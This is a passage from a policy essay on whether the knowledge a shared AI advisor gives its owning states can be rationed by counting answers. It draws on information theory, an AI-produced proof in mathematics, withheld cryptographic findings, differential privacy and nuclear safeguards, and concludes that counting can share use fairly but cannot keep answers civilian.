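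Measuring answers in bits has a further problem when the answer comes from reasoning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The product of two very large prime numbers completely determines the primes, so by the standard measure an advisor that names them adds no information. But the asker may have no computer that could find them, and some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of finding them.

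Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It handles the problem of the primes better than the standard theory does, but it would not give the owners a threshold. The amount depends on the observer, so the same answer could have a different epiplexity for each state. Epiplexity also does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, such as building a weapon.

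### A five-page proof and an unpublished weakness

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in that space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space that the rule maps into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, has a closed invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones. Claude's paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace.

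Experts had not agreed on which answer to expect. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, then withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo also argued for the opposite answer in 2023. Claude's paper is five pages long.

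The number of bits in those five pages depends on how they are counted. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) gives the size of the paper's source file as 22,064 bytes, which is 176,512 bits. The answer to the original question is "no", which is one bit. Because the proof follows from the axioms of mathematics, an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it, so the count would be zero. The owners would have to choose one of these counts before they could charge anyone for the answer.

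They would also have to decide where to start counting. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that Claude's construction drew on an October result from OpenAI about a related but easier problem. An asker who already had that result was closer to the final answer, which may be partly why five pages were enough.

Nobody seems to have suggested a military use for the invariant subspace result. The other case is more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

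Anthropic had treated earlier findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The important difference between the July and December findings was presumably what an attacker could do with them. The companies have not published the length of the December findings, and it is hard to see why length would have influenced the decision.

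The public statement was a few paragraphs long and gave no technical details. Every rival laboratory could still learn from it that there was something to find, which is roughly the information in one yes-or-no answer. The news also had effects well beyond cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards restrict a subject, so someone has to decide which requests fall under it. A government that asks about weaknesses in a cipher may want to read a rival's messages, or to replace the cipher before a rival can read the government's own messages. The companies justify research into such attacks partly by saying that it gives defenders time to act.

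### A query budget that works

Computer scientists have nevertheless developed a way to measure and limit how much the answers from a database reveal about the people whose records it holds. This method, called differential privacy, is the best evidence that knowledge can be rationed by counting. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have diabetes. If the exact answer drops from 412 on Monday to 411 on Tuesday, and only one patient has left in between, anyone who knows who left also knows that this person has diabetes. To prevent this, the database adds a random error to each answer. The designers choose a privacy-loss parameter, ε, for each query. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718.

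At a privacy loss of 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so one patient's record can change the probability of an answer by about 10% at most. For a simple count, the random error would typically be around ten patients. A researcher could average out the errors by asking the same question repeatedly, but each repetition adds to the total privacy loss. If the limit is 1, the database stops answering after ten queries at 0.1, which together can change the probabilities by a factor of at most 1.105^10, or about 2.7.

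This does serve as a significant quantity for answers. The hospital does not have to ask why anyone wants the figures, and the protection holds no matter how much the researchers already know or how powerful their computers are. It is also related to the guarantee about guessing, since Issa and colleagues show that a limit on the privacy loss in one variant, local differential privacy, also limits leakage by their measure.

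Differential privacy works because the designers know before the first query which database records they are protecting, and can calculate how much any one of them could affect an answer. The owners of a shared advisor have no list of all militarily useful facts. They couldn't complete one, because the advisor might discover a new fact tomorrow, or an old one might become useful once an army had the right equipment. Without a complete list, nobody can calculate what share of those facts an answer gives away.

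The random errors would also be a problem. A researcher can usually tolerate a count that is off by ten patients, but an engineer can't use an alloy recipe with random mistakes in it.

Differential privacy is also designed to leave general knowledge unprotected. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums whether or not that smoker took part. Under differential privacy, this is not a loss of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record. General knowledge about materials, diseases and machines is most of what the owners would want from an advisor and also what they would fear giving a rival.

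Differential privacy could still serve a narrower purpose. For example, if several states gave the advisor confidential health records, a privacy budget could limit what each state learned about the others' patients.

### Facts that are sensitive only together

Questions that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the owners would never have approved. Governments have a related problem with their own documents. Under Executive Order 13526, the American rules on official secrets, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone, and that connection meets the normal standard for classification. For example, a government agency's full telephone directory shows how many people work in each unit, even though any one number in it may be harmless.

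The order does not set a number of facts at which a compilation becomes secret, so a collection of two facts may qualify even if one of 10,000 does not. An official with the right authority has to judge what the collection reveals and whether its release could damage national security.

This judgment at least differs from a purpose judgment, because the official decides what the facts reveal without having to guess what a reader plans to do with them. A panel of experts from all the owners might try to judge a state's queries the same way. But the panel would have to read the queries together, including those the state most wanted to keep private. Its members would also come from rival governments, whereas an American official who classifies an American document does not have to persuade China that the decision was right.

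### Physics and convention

A defender of counting could reply that the IAEA's significant quantities are conventions too. Critics have proposed 1 kg of plutonium instead of 8 kg, and the line at 20% enrichment has an awkward history, but the agency still finds both the 8 kg figure and the 20% line useful. On this view, the owners should pick a reasonable number of answers and publish it in advance, even if it may not be exactly right.

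This reply is partly correct. An agreed limit can be useful even if nobody can justify the exact figure, because a state that exceeds it has clearly broken a rule. Speed limits work this way, and few drivers could explain why a road's limit is 50 km/h instead of 48.

But speed limits work partly because a faster car takes longer to stop and hits harder. Physics also keeps the dispute over plutonium within a factor of about eight. Nothing known sets such limits for answers. A single answer might be enough for a serious military advantage, or even a million might be too few. If one owner proposed a limit of 1,000 answers and another proposed ten million, no known experiment could show which was closer to the right number.

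A state can also choose which questions to ask. Each kilogram of separated plutonium is about as useful to a bomb maker as the next, so a state that can take only half as much can make roughly half as many bombs. But suppose a defence ministry has 1,000 questions for the advisor, and ten of them are worth more than all the others together. If the owners cut its allowance to 500, it will drop the least useful ones and keep those ten. A general limit would probably hurt civilian users first, since the government would decide whose questions to give up.

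Someone may yet find a limit for a particular field. Experts might establish, for instance, that a certain kind of weapon requires answers to at least several hundred separate problems, none of which a state could solve without help. But inspectors would again have to read the queries to know which ones were about those problems.

### What counting can still do

Counting remains useful if the owners want something other than a purely civilian advisor. Counting could help them share the advisor fairly, limit how much they all use it, or prevent any state from keeping an answer to itself.

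With equal shares, the five owners of the invented site would each get a fifth of its capacity, or 19.7 million of the 98.5 million queries. Inspectors could check this from the ledger and the separate balances for each state's chips, without knowing what anyone had asked. Equal shares would also stop a rich or well-connected owner from crowding out the others. The owners would still have to agree on what "equal" means, a political question they could settle once, before anyone asked anything. Under equal shares per state, a country of ten million people would have about two queries per person, while a country of a billion would have about one for every 50 people.

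Even with equal shares, a state with more laboratories, factories and trained engineers would get more out of the same answer, including for its army. Equal shares also would not keep the questions civilian, because each owner could use its whole share for weapons research.

A cap on total use would serve other aims the owners might have, such as saving electricity, avoiding dependence on the advisor or slowing the pace of change so that governments could adjust. Inspectors could verify the cap with the same chip-hour balance, and the owners could make it hard to exceed by building a small site. A cap would also restrict military work that needs a constant supply of answers, such as planning every unit's supplies every day, which would quickly reach the limit. It would not stop a planner who had only one decisive question.

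A very low cap on queries could make purpose judgments more practical, although it would not replace them. If a reviewer needed five minutes per query, 98.5 million queries would take about a million eight-hour working days, while 10,000 queries would take just over 100 days. At that lower volume, the owners could have people read every query, if they were willing to allow it.

The most ambitious arrangement would open every answer to all the owners. Inspectors would check that the ledger and a shared library contained the same answers. A missing answer would be a violation whatever it was about, much as missing plutonium needs an explanation wherever it went. No owner could use the advisor to gain knowledge that the others lacked, and a state would have little reason to ask how to defeat a rival's defences if the rival would see the reply. This comes closest to addressing the owners' original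 fear of a secret military advantage without anyone judging purposes.

If answers were open, a health ministry could not ask about an unannounced outbreak in private, because the answer would usually reveal the question. The owners could delay publication, but a six-month delay would give the state that asked that long to exploit the answer before its rivals saw it.

Some answers are also dangerous no matter who has them. If a shared advisor had found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 under this rule, every owner would have received them at once, and the owner slowest to replace its encryption would have been the most exposed. The owners could keep such answers out of the library, but somebody would have to decide which ones, and a state might claim the exception for an answer it merely wanted to keep to itself. The rule would not protect countries outside the arrangement, since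 the owners could all use the advisor for military work and share the results.
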